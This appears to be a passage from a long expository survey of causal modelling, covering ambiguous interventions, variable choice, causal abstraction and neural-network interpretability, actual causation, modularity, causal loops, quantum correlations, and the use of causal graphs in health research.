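Spirtes and Scheines use probabilities instead. They treat LDL and HDL as either high or low, and call the total "medium" if exactly one of them is high. A person with a medium total has an 80% chance of heart disease if LDL is the high one and a 10% chance if HDL is. By their figures, 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, because most of them have high LDL. But if a doctor sets a patient's total to medium, the patient's risk becomes 80% or 10%, depending on which kind is high afterwards.

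A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If the trial drug raised HDL and kept LDL low, the researchers would find a risk of 10%, and they couldn't tell from their data that another drug could produce the same total cholesterol and a risk of 80%. Spirtes and Scheines call such a single figure misleading. They would accept an answer that gives the whole range, one that weights the possibilities by their probability, or "can't tell".

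Ambiguous interventions also undermine a way of inferring causes from correlations. In the same example, HDL causes one other disease and LDL causes another. These two diseases are independent, but total cholesterol is correlated with both. Given faithfulness, this pattern should imply that total cholesterol causes neither disease, but a drug that brings the total to medium by raising HDL would increase the rate of the HDL disease from 34% to 90%. An algorithm that allows for ambiguous interventions has to return "can't tell" here instead of "no effect".

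Suppose instead that the risk of heart disease is 10% with low total cholesterol, 30% with medium and 80% with high, whichever kind of cholesterol makes up the total. Every way of setting the total to medium then gives a risk of 30%, so total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease, though still not on the other two diseases. A variable can therefore be a suitable cause of one thing and not of another.

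This second case violates faithfulness because heart disease is independent of LDL and HDL given total cholesterol, and the graph doesn't imply that independence. If faithfulness always held, no summary of several causes would ever have a definite effect. Spirtes and Scheines therefore weaken the assumption to allow such cases. They leave open whether any general algorithm can be both reliable and informative when interventions may be ambiguous.

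### The same system in different variables

It may seem that the researchers only needed to measure a second variable. But the effect of the total then depends on which one they add. In the invented example, risk = 2 × LDL − HDL, and we can write this equation in three other ways:

| Second variable | Equation | Effect of raising the total by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | risk = 2 × total − 3 × HDL | +20 |
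| LDL | risk = 3 × LDL − total | −10 |
| LDL − HDL | risk = 0.5 × total + 1.5 × (LDL − HDL) | +5 |

All three equations are true of the same people. They give different effects because each holds something different fixed while the total changes.

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, studies such redescriptions in general. In his simplest example, two particles stay where they are on a line, and their positions, P and Q, are independent across many such pairs. Somebody decides to describe them with two other variables:

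C = 2P + Q

D = P + 2Q

No information is lost, since P = (2C − D)/3 and Q = (2D − C)/3. Suppose P is 2 and Q is 3, so that C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so an intervention on one old variable changes both new ones. Likewise, lowering C to 4 while keeping D at 8 moves both particles, the first from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4.

With Spirtes's figures, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, but neither causes the other. They have no common cause either, because the positions describe the same facts as C and D rather than causing them. Reichenbach's common-cause principle therefore fails for C and D, although it holds for the positions.

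Arrows can appear and disappear too. Suppose that a pupil's mark at the end of the year equals her mark at the start plus a gain, and that the gain doesn't depend on where she started. A graph of the two marks has an arrow from the first to the second. If we replace the final mark with the gain, there is no arrow. In another of Spirtes's examples, A affects B but B doesn't affect A:

B = 3A + noise

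Let C be 2A + B and D be A + 2B. Once the system has settled, the new variables satisfy

C = D − noise

D = (4/3)C + noise,

where the two noise terms are different mixtures of the original ones. One arrow has become a loop.

Even the direction of an arrow can change. If drugs act on HDL and LDL separately, a drug for HDL changes the total, and a drug for LDL changes the total without changing HDL. An experimenter would draw an arrow from HDL to the total. But suppose one drug changes the total without changing the difference between HDL and LDL, and another changes the difference without changing the total. Both drugs change HDL, but only the first changes the total, so the same reasoning gives an arrow from the total to HDL. Spirtes thinks a drug that changes the total but not the difference wouldn't be surprising. The link between HDL and the total is arithmetic, but someone who didn't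 know how the laboratory calculated the total could easily mistake the link for a mechanism.

*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general. The title refers to "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. "Grue" is well defined, but nobody would want to use it in a law of nature.

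Many people will feel that P and Q are the real variables and that C and D are like grue. Spirtes considers the argument that, because the particles are in different places, changing C while keeping D the same means changing both positions at once by coordinated amounts, and no signal can travel between them fast enough to arrange that reliably. He replies that the prediction about what happens if C changes and D doesn't is correct even if C changes by accident. He also replies that most of the variables social scientists study aren't in different places. Inflation and GDP belong to the same economy, and extraversion and agreeableness to the same person. Nobody knows whether psychologists' list of personality traits is more like P and Q or more like C and D.

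### Criteria for good variables

Woodward (2016), in *The problem of variable choice*, assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them. One is that it should be clear what an intervention on the variable would be, and that every way of setting it to a given value should have the same effect on the outcome of interest. Total cholesterol fails this criterion if LDL and HDL have opposite effects, because the same total can be made up of different amounts of each.

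Another criterion is that it should be possible to set each variable to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. This rules out a model that includes LDL, HDL and total cholesterol, because setting two of them determines the third. He also prefers variables whose relations stay the same when background conditions change.

Woodward and others have discussed a further criterion, proportionality. Stephen Yablo described a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and now pecks at a scarlet one. "It was red" is a better answer to why it pecked than "it was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson as well. But Laura Franklin-Hall objected that this reasoning can also favor a worse explanation. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if somebody had tickled it or offered it food. Then "it saw something red, or somebody tickled it, or somebody offered it food"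 fits the pecking even more closely than "it was red", but explains it less well. So proportionality can't be the only criterion, and its defenders need another reason to reject variables that lump unrelated things together.

Philosophers disagree about whether such criteria rest on nature or on people's interests. Some think that good variables describe natural properties, such as being green rather than "grue". Woodward instead justifies the criteria by how well they serve the aims of causal inquiry, above all finding out what would happen if we changed something. This doesn't make the choice of variables arbitrary. A doctor may choose to study heart disease because of her interests, but whether total cholesterol has a definite effect on it depends on what LDL and HDL do. The appeal to natural properties has a more serious weakness, because it gives a psychologist no way to find out whether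 extraversion is a mixture.

### Obesity

The demand for clear interventions led to a dispute among epidemiologists. In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the question in their title is too vague to have an answer. Researchers usually measure obesity by body-mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. A man can lower his index through exercise, diet or surgery, and these may affect his lifespan differently even if he loses the same weight. So there is no single answer to how long he would live with an index of 25. In Rubin's terms, the treatment has more than one version. Ibeling and Icard, who treat tables of potential outcomes as summaries of finer ones, regard Rubin's assumption as a condition that a good summary must meet.

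Jan Vandenbroucke, Alex Broadbent and Neil Pearce replied in 2016 that epidemiologists had discovered important causes without first specifying an intervention, and that requiring one would discourage research on things like obesity. Pearl replied in 2018 that "the effect of obesity" describes how nature works, whether or not anyone can change a person's weight without changing anything else. In his view, a doctor can combine that effect with a particular diet's other effects.

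The two sides are partly talking about different problems. Exercise strengthens the heart even in people who lose no weight, so it isn't an intervention on weight by Woodward's definition. Pearl is right that this side effect doesn't make the effect of weight itself ambiguous. But body-mass index doesn't distinguish fat from muscle, or fat around the organs from fat under the skin. Losing ten kilograms of muscle is a different change from losing ten kilograms of fat, just as raising HDL differs from raising LDL. In a model that contains only the index, "do(index = 25)" could refer to any of these changes in weight.

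VanderWeele and Hernán showed that researchers can sometimes interpret such an effect as an average over the versions of the treatment that people actually had. This average is well defined but specific to the population studied. If most people in a town lose weight by dieting, the town's average may be no guide to the effect of a surgical programme.

However, no treatment is completely specific. "An hour of exercise a day" includes swimming and running, and running can be fast or slow. Hernán and Taubman need the remaining differences not to affect the outcome, but they can't reasonably demand a treatment with only one version.

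### Exact transformations

Causal abstraction makes that condition exact. It compares a detailed causal model with a coarse one, and the best-known early definition comes from Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), who called the relation an exact transformation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state it with two maps. One, τ, takes each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse model. The other, ω, takes each permitted intervention on the detailed model to an intervention on the coarse model. For every permitted intervention i, it must be true that

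τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model.

In other words, intervening and then coarsening gives the same result as coarsening and then intervening.

The smallest useful case has two causes, A and B, and an effect, Y. The coarse model replaces A and B with their sum, S.

Suppose that Y = A + B, and that a coarser model replaces A and B with their sum S, so that Y = S. If we set A to 7 and B to 3 in the original model, Y is 10. In the coarse model this intervention becomes do(S = 10), and Y is again 10. Any other way of making the sum 10 gives the same result, so S is a legitimate cause of Y.

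Now suppose that Y = 2A − B, as in the cholesterol example. Setting A to 10 and B to 0 makes Y equal 20, while setting A to 0 and B to 10 makes it −10. Both interventions become do(S = 10) in the coarse model. Any equation for Y in terms of S gives only one value when S = 10, so it will be wrong for at least one of the two interventions.

The same test works for any equation Y = aA + bB. Raising A by 1 and lowering B by 1 leaves S unchanged but changes Y by a − b. So S has a definite effect on Y only if a = b.

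However, the definition considers only permitted interventions, so restricting them can make a coarse model qualify. Suppose a researcher permits only diets that keep A and B equal. Then A = B = S/2, so Y = 2A − B = S/2, and the coarse model with the equation Y = S/2 is an exact transformation. This is harmless if no other diets are ever used, but a reader who sees only the coarse model will get the wrong prediction for every other diet.

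Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern closed this gap in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019). In their definitions, the map between states determines which interventions count, so a researcher can't choose convenient ones. Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, also requires each coarse variable to correspond to its own group of detailed variables, with no overlap between groups. In the usual case, where the map covers every combination of values in a group, each way of making A + B equal to 10 counts as setting S to 10, so the definition itself rules out S as a cause of Y = 2A − B.

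One of their examples is a referendum with 100 voters, in which a campaign can broadcast one, both or neither of two advertisements. If the result depends only on how many people vote in favour, we can replace the 100 individual votes with that number. We couldn't do this if some votes counted double, because the result would also depend on who voted in favour.

### One definition for several notions of abstraction

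Other researchers have proposed further definitions of abstraction, and Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is no agreement on which to use when. That paper and *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) independently try to unify the definitions with category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes fit together. Both define an abstraction as a natural transformation, which is roughly a family of maps that give the same result whether we apply them before or after a process. Rubenstein's equation has this form, with interventions as the processes.

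Englberger and Dhami also work out which coarse graphs can be made from a detailed one. A researcher may merge two variables into one, as long as this doesn't create a loop. She may also delete a variable and join its causes directly to its effect, but only if it has at most one direct effect. In the smoking graph she may delete tar, which leaves an arrow from smoking to cancer, but not the gene that affects both smoking and cancer. They prove that anything the do-calculus derives from such a coarse graph also holds for the detailed one, even when there are unmeasured confounders. This matters in practice because researchers who study smoking don't have a graph of every cell in the lungs.

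They distinguish two ways to group a variable's values. To simplify the middle of the chain advertisements → votes → result, we can group together all the patterns of votes that lead to the same result. Or we can group the patterns so that, once we know the group, also knowing the advertisements doesn't help us infer which pattern occurred. For this second grouping, it may be enough to know how many people in a set of similar voters were in favour, even if some of them tended to vote that way from the start. A campaign manager who wants to compare advertisements could use the second grouping. The cholesterol problem concerns the first, because it arises from treating two states with different effects as the same.

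Usually, an abstraction only requires interventions to have matching results in the coarse and detailed models. Lorenz and Tull also consider a stronger requirement, that each mechanism of the coarse model match a particular arrangement of detailed mechanisms. They find that Englberger and Dhami's definition, after a correction, imposes this requirement. They don't yet know how many ordinary scientific examples would satisfy it.

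These papers make it much easier to compare definitions, and the result about the do-calculus is valuable. But they don't provide a way to choose which variables to use, because the definitions apply only once a map between the two models is given.

### When a system carries out a computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard use abstraction to answer the old question in the philosophy of mind of when a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a particular computation. They treat the computation as a coarse causal model. The system carries it out if that model is an abstraction of the system, possibly after redescribing the system in other variables.

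Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Given two pairs of objects, the subject has to judge whether the relation within one pair (same or different) is also the relation within the other. An obvious method is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results.

A small artificial neural network can do this. For the first pair, with values x₁ and x₂, one unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the objects are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ. So the variable "the first pair match" corresponds to whether the two units have equal values, and the obvious method is a constructive abstraction of the network.

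In a network that had learned the task from examples, Geiger and other colleagues found no group of units that corresponded to a single comparison. They did find the method after they rotated the space of the units' values, which means replacing the values with weighted sums of those values. This is a redescription like the change from P and Q to C and D, but here the mixed variables were the useful ones.

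### When every network computes everything

Redescription also creates a difficulty for defining computation. Philosophers have long worried that "carrying out a computation" might mean nothing. John Searle remarked that, on a loose enough definition, the wall behind him was running a word processor. Requiring the system to have the right causal structure was supposed to rule out such cases.

Geiger and colleagues give a circuit that tests whether it does. The circuit has one component, D₁, that reports whether the first pair match, and another, D₂, that works out the final answer from all four objects in a single step. Only D₂ affects the output. Nothing in the circuit compares the second pair. But we can define a new variable, E, which is "same" if D₁ and D₂ agree and "different" if they don't:

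| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Same | Different | Yes | No | Different |
| Different | Same | No | No | Same |
| Different | Different | No | Yes | Different |

E always indicates whether the second pair match. Described in the variables D₁ and E, the circuit compares each pair and then compares the results, so it carries out the obvious method after all. But to set "the first pair match" to "no" in this description, an engineer has to fix D₁ at "no" and also rewire D₂ so that it ignores the first pair and outputs the opposite of whether the second pair match.

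Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that any network that gives the same answers as an algorithm also carries out that algorithm under some redescription, provided the network is large enough and its layers lose almost no information. So if we allow every possible redescription, nearly every network that solves a task carries out nearly every algorithm for it.

Geiger and colleagues accept this conclusion. They note that the redescriptions are extremely complicated, and that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in experiments despite knowing they existed. They also argue that an engineer could use such a redescription to control the system. But it may lack explanatory value. A good explanation should let us predict what the system will do with new inputs. If a child has learned the obvious method with shapes and faces, we would expect her to manage with arrows as soon as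 she can tell up from down. A redescription made to fit one set of inputs gives us no reason to expect that it will work on others.

This is a sensible standard, but it means that we can't tell from abstraction alone what a system computes. Many researchers allow only linear redescriptions, such as rotations. These have helped predict how language models handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. But some small networks store information in ways that no linear redescription reveals, so the restriction can't be right for every system.

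### Tests on simulated systems

Coarse models are rarely exact abstractions, so researchers need to measure the error. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures on ten systems for which scientists already agree on a good coarse description. The systems included a gas of simulated particles, described coarsely by the gas laws; simulated predators and prey, described by equations for their numbers; and a 1970s processor, simulated both transistor by transistor and at the level of its instructions. For each system, the researchers also built faulty versions by changing the detailed model, the coarse model or the map between them. A good measure had to assign an error of at most 0.10 to a valid description and at least 0.15 to a faulty one.

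Measures based on interventions detected the faults best, while measures of how well the coarse model fitted ordinary observations didn't detect them reliably. The researchers' own measure averages the disagreement between the two models' results under random interventions. It also disturbs the parts of the detailed system that the coarse model leaves out, to check that they make no difference.

They then designed six faults that are hard to detect without the right intervention, and ran each test 100 times. Their measure was the only one that detected all six, but it missed two without the check on omitted parts. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, though the gas needed more.

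Rare errors take more interventions to find. In one experiment, the faulty description of a sorting program was wrong only when the first item on the list was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. If a description is wrong in one case out of a hundred, about 300 random interventions give a 95% chance of encountering the error.

These results are good evidence that interventions reveal faults that observations miss. They are weaker evidence that the measure will help scientists who don't yet know the right description, because the researchers built the correct maps by hand. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated map could still pass the test.

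### How much of the dependence remains

Abstraction settles some disputes about variables. Once we have a detailed model and a map from its variables to coarser ones, whether total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease is a mathematical question, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's interests or intuitions. Abstraction also explains why the same variable can be a good cause for one purpose and a bad one for another.

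But somebody had to choose the variables of the detailed model as well. LDL itself comes in particles of different sizes, so a critic could ask whether "raise LDL by 10" is ambiguous in its turn. Moving to a finer model answers that question and may raise it again. Nor can abstraction choose between two descriptions that contain the same information. Geiger and colleagues report that any redescription from which we can recover the original variables is an exact transformation, as long as we translate the interventions too. The definition therefore treats P and Q and the mixtures C and D as equals. So abstraction states the dependence exactly but doesn't remove it. (Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets, which don't start from a fixed list of variables, are an attempt to go further.)

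People who describe the particles by their positions and people who use C and D will agree about the result of every particular action, if they translate correctly. They disagree only about which actions count as changing one variable and leaving the other alone. All three cholesterol equations give the same risk for a patient whose LDL rises by 10 and whose HDL stays the same. A hospital choosing between two drugs can therefore compare the drugs' effects without deciding which variables are the real ones.

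The dependence is more of a problem for Woodward's rule, which counts something as a cause without qualification if it is a contributing cause relative to at least one set of variables. By that rule total cholesterol causes heart disease, because it has an effect in each of the three equations. But it raises the risk in two of them and lowers it in the other, and the rule omits the direction of the effect, which a patient would most want to know.

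## Whether one formalism covers every kind of causation

Pluralists doubt that any single rule is enough, because they think "cause" names several relations that usually occur together. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished dependence, where one event wouldn't have happened without another, from production, where one event brings about another through a connecting process. The gardener's failure to water the plant is a case of dependence without production. According to a note in Hitchcock (2007), Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer accept such omissions as genuine causes, Helen Beebee rejects them, and Hall and Phil Dowe give them a secondary status. A pluralist can agree that structural causal models describe dependence well without expecting them to describe everything else that people call causation.

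### Suzy and Billy

Whether smoking causes cancer is a question about a general relation, while a court that asks whether faulty brakes caused a crash is looking for an actual cause, the cause of one particular event. Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which the faulty brakes caused the crash if it would not have happened with working brakes.

The but-for test fails in a well-known story. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim was just as good, so if Suzy hadn't thrown, his stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. Her throw therefore doesn't count as a cause under the test, yet nearly everyone says that it broke the bottle and his didn't.

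The equation "the bottle breaks if Suzy throws or Billy throws" can't explain this judgement, because it treats the children alike. Halpern and Pearl therefore added variables for whose stone hits:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy doesn't hit

bottle breaks = Suzy hits or Billy hits

They published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again. In the 2015 version, one or more events are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

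1. The events and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold these at their actual values and change the events, the outcome doesn't happen.
3. No smaller part of the events meets the first two conditions.

Suzy threw and the bottle broke, which satisfies condition 1. For condition 2, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone didn't hit and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw. Then neither stone hits, and the bottle doesn't break. A single event has no smaller part that could meet these conditions by itself, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's stone still breaks the bottle, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

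Condition 3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without this condition, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

### Why Halpern and Pearl revised the definition

The 2001 version let us set other variables to values they didn't actually have, so we could show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy never threw. It also required that the outcome still happen when the supposed cause was present and the other variables had their imagined values, even if we returned any of the remaining variables to their actual values. This requirement ruled out Billy's throw as a cause.

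Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which the 2001 definition was too permissive. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't. The 2005 version requires the outcome to happen even if only some of these imagined changes are made. If C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

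The 2005 version still gave odd results. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate gets none. The votes for B then count as causes of A's victory, because they would have mattered if eight of A's supporters had voted for the third candidate. The 2015 version excludes such cases because it lets us hold variables fixed only at their actual values.

It also has some results that a court might not like. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. The causes depend on how much was enough to kill them:

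| Lethal amount | Actual cause in the 2015 version |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company's dumping |
| 80 kg | A's dumping only |
| 50 kg | Both companies' dumping together, but neither alone |

In the middle case, the law would typically hold B responsible as well. Halpern suggests leaving this to a separate measure of blame that accounts for what each company knew.

### Same equations, opposite verdicts

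No definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can deal with another kind of case. Lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match, either of which is enough to burn it down:

fire = lightning or match

Now suppose that a bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and never poisoned it:

survival = antidote or no poison

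Both conditions on the right are true in both stories, so the models differ only in their labels. Yet most people call the lightning a cause of the fire and deny that the antidote was a cause of survival. Under the 2015 definition, the lightning and the match are each part of the cause of the fire, and the antidote and the absence of poison are likewise each part of the cause of survival. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations".

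*Structural Equations and Causation* (Hall 2007) proposes that the missing element is a distinction between a system's default state and departures from it. Unpoisoned coffee is the default, while lightning is a departure. Hitchcock (2009), in a reply with the same title, defended the structural approach and gave counterexamples to Hall's own theory. But he and Halpern also added normality to the definition. In their version, the imagined situation that shows an event to be a cause must be at least as normal as what happened. A forest with no lightning and no arsonist passes this test, but a cup of coffee with poison and no antidote doesn't.

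Normality can also explain why people disagree about causes when they agree on all the equations, as Halpern and Hitchcock point out in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). If either the gardener or his neighbour had watered the plant, it would have lived. Both failures pass the but-for test, but most people blame only the gardener because watering was his job. Somebody who thought neighbours ought to help might blame both.

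This is a plausible account of how people use the word, but it makes actual causation depend partly on expectations and duties, which no experiment on the plant could reveal. Actual causation also depends on the choice of variables. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer switches a train to the right-hand track, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Her action isn't a cause of the train's arrival if one variable records which track it took, but it becomes one if "went left" and "went right" are separate variables, because we can then hold "went left" at no and suppose that she didn't touch the switch. Halpern again needs normality to exclude that situation.

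### The search in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still proposing definitions. Andreas and Guenther (2022) start from a model with no information about whether the effect occurred, and ask whether the effect follows when the cause is added. A 2025 version of their theory also labels values as default or deviant. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) shows that this version is sensitive to how the equations are written. Adding "C or not C" to every equation does not change the system's behavior, but it makes every variable count as an effect of C, which changes which equations the test must keep.

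Sander Beckers's definition, in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), also covers models in which the causes don't determine the effect. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) generalizes the Halpern-Pearl approach so that it no longer needs structural equations and can use Lewis's theory of counterfactuals instead. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) proves that Halpern's 2015 definition is equivalent to one that doesn't use interventions.

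*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions the most influential, but says that a universal definition is still elusive and that some philosophers have stopped looking for one. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. The 2015 version of his and Pearl's definition has passed that test at least in part, since *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses it to explain single decisions, such as refusing a loan.

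Questions about what caused a particular event are among the most common causal questions, so the lack of agreement counts against any claim that structural equations define "cause" in all its uses. A hospital can still estimate the effect of open surgery without deciding what caused any one patient's recovery.

### A toaster and a bomb

Cartwright's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns the assumption that lets us replace one equation and keep the rest. In *Modularity* (2001), she describes a toaster in which a lever moves the rack and also breaks the electric circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move it independently, yet the lever's movement causes the rack's. She concludes that a causal system doesn't need a separate cause for each effect.

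Cartwright rejects the reply that the bolt is the rack's separate cause. She thinks it confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the reasons why the toaster works as it does. She also finds it odd that whether C causes E should depend on how C itself came about. If every causal system were modular, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse. We would have to say that the parts of a bomb sealed so that nobody could reach one part without affecting the others didn't cause its explosion.

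Modular systems are easier to test, but Cartwright denies that this makes modularity part of what causation is. Suppose turning a knob by one notch raises X by 2 and Y by 10, and an engineer knows that 4 of the 10 do not come through X. The other 6 do, so each unit of X raises Y by 3. Even if the knob affected Y only through X, she would have to know that before she could attribute the whole rise in Y to X.

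Daniel Hausman and Woodward had used modularity to defend the causal Markov condition. Roughly, they argued that once we fix a variable's direct causes, anything that still makes it vary acts like an intervention on it. In a modular system, such an intervention changes only the variable's effects, so the variable must be independent of everything else. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they admitted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in this argument and restated it. They also questioned her claim that the condition typically fails and were not persuaded by some of her other criticisms.

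A defender of structural models has a simpler reply to the toaster example. An engineer could unbolt the rack and move it by hand, and the equations correctly predict that the lever would stay where it was. Cartwright could answer that this would be a different machine. She distinguishes replacing one law from giving each effect its own cause, and she uses the toaster to question the second. But she also sees no grounds for assuming that the right replacement laws are always possible.

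She seems right that a causal system isn't modular by definition. This is an objection to Woodward's account of what causation is, more than to the use of the models, since people can use an intact toaster without knowing what would happen if the rack moved alone. The practical danger is in predicting the effects of policies. If a government changes one rule and people change other habits in response, a model that keeps its other equations the same will give the wrong prediction.

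### Loops

Most of the theorems about causal graphs assume that there are no loops, but prices and wages affect each other, as do predators and prey. Loops cause trouble because their equations may not have exactly one solution, as in the case of Anna and Ben's party. Suppose instead that two countries each decide how many warships to build by looking at the other:

| Each country wants | Solution |
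|---|---|
| Half as many as the other, plus 3 | 6 ships each |
| One more than the other | None |
| Twice as many as the other, plus 1 | −1 ships each |

Only the top row is well behaved. If a treaty limits one country to 2 ships, the other will want 4. In the bottom row the equations have a solution, but the real fleets would grow without limit and never approach it.

A system that has settled can also mislead a researcher about its causes. Let water flow into a bath at 10 litres a minute, and let the outflow equal the size of the drain's opening times the depth. With an opening of 1 the water settles at a depth of 10, and with an opening of 2 it settles at 5. In both cases the outflow ends up at 10. Someone who studied only settled baths might draw this graph:

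inflow → outflow → depth ← opening

The graph fits every observation. But if somebody keeps topping up a bath with a drain opening of 2 to hold the depth at 8, the outflow will be 16, while the graph predicts 10.

One remedy is to treat the loop as a chain of causes through time, as Wold and Strotz did. Another is to allow loops in the structural model and keep track of which equation belongs to which variable. In the bath example, the depth stops changing when inflow equals outflow, so that equation belongs to depth. Setting the depth to 8 removes that equation and leaves outflow = 2 × 8 = 16, which is correct. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) develops the general theory of such models. These models keep many of the useful properties of loop-free ones if the equations for every group of variables have exactly one solution for any values of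 the other variables.

D-separation needs a repair as well. Let X and Y be independent numbers between −1 and 1, and let A and B form a loop:

A = X × B + noise₁

B = Y × A + noise₂

Ordinary d-separation implies that X and Y are independent once we know A and B. But solving the equations gives

A = (noise₁ + X × noise₂)/(1 − XY),

and the joint probability density of the four variables contains the factor 1 − xy, which doesn't split into one part for X and another for Y. They are therefore dependent. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (2018) uses a stricter test, σ-separation, in which knowing a variable doesn't block a path that continues inside that variable's own loop. A graph with loops then implies fewer independences, so data can tell us less about it.

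The original theory didn't cover causal loops, but adding them hasn't required a new idea of what a cause is. The theory still uses the same equations and the same operation of replacing one of them.

### Entangled particles

Quantum physics requires a larger change. In one experiment, two experimenters far apart each receive one of a pair of particles. Each chooses one of two measurements, labeled 0 and 1, and gets one of two outcomes. With suitable measurements, the outcomes match about 85% of the time, except when both choose measurement 1, in which case the outcomes differ about 85% of the time.

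The obvious explanation is that the particles left their source with something in common that determined their behaviour:

S → A ← common cause → B ← T

Here S and T are the choices and A and B the outcomes. Suppose that each particle has a predetermined outcome for each measurement. If the outcomes match for choices (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), then all four predetermined outcomes are the same, so they also match for (1,1), where they should differ. No set of outcomes can meet more than three of the four requirements, so a common cause can achieve a success rate of at most 75%, averaged over the four pairs of choices. This is a version of a theorem by the physicist John Bell, and quantum theory predicts a higher rate.

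Other graphs can also produce the 85%. One adds an influence from S to B that travels faster than light. In another, something in the past affects both the particles and the experimenters' choices. A third lets causes act backwards in time. But neither experimenter can learn anything about the other's choice from their own outcome alone. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, prove that no loop-free causal graph can explain both this fact and the 85% without fine-tuning (a violation of faithfulness).

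The proof works by elimination. S is independent of T and of B, so without fine-tuning there can be no arrow or hidden common cause between S and either of them. The same holds between T and A. An arrow from A to B would connect S with B, and one from B to A would connect T with A. Only a hidden common cause can link A and B, and that brings back the 75% limit.

As an example of fine-tuning, suppose S affects B faster than light, but only through whether S matches a hidden coin toss. If the coin is exactly fair, B's outcome alone reveals nothing about S. But if the coin is slightly biased, an experimenter could send messages faster than light.

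A thermostat also violates faithfulness, by design. Wood and Spekkens discuss a comparable explanation by the physicist Antony Valentini, who works on a theory in which particles influence one another faster than light. He suggests that the particles have settled into an equilibrium that hides this influence. Small departures from that equilibrium would allow faster-than-light signals, which physicists have never observed.

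Robert Spekkens and other physicists have since developed quantum causal models. These keep Bell's graph, but the common cause is a quantum system instead of a variable with a definite value, and the probabilities follow quantum rules. The outcomes can then agree as often as they do in experiments, and the graph alone implies that neither experimenter can signal to the other. Reichenbach's principle no longer holds in its original form, because the common cause has no value that would screen off one outcome from the other.

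This result counts against structural causal models as a complete theory of causation. Physicists intervene on entangled particles just as doctors intervene on patients, so such a theory should cover both. The idea of an intervention still applies, since choosing S makes no difference to B. The assumption that every common cause is a variable with a value is safe in the kidney stone example, but for entangled particles, physicists have had to either give it up or accept fine-tuning to keep it.

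## Use in the sciences and how well the methods work

Most people who use causal models want to answer practical questions, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. The number of users is weak evidence that the models work, because researchers also adopt methods that are merely in fashion. Stronger evidence would be that the models had settled questions other methods could not, or that their answers agreed with experiments.

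### Who uses causal graphs

Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, searched for health studies from 1999 to 2017 that used causal graphs. They found 234, of which 172 were published in 2015 or later. A typical graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Of the articles, 38% didn't make their graph available, only 21% stated which effect they were trying to estimate, and none reported checking the graph against the data. Tennant and colleagues thought graphs were still relatively rare in health research overall.

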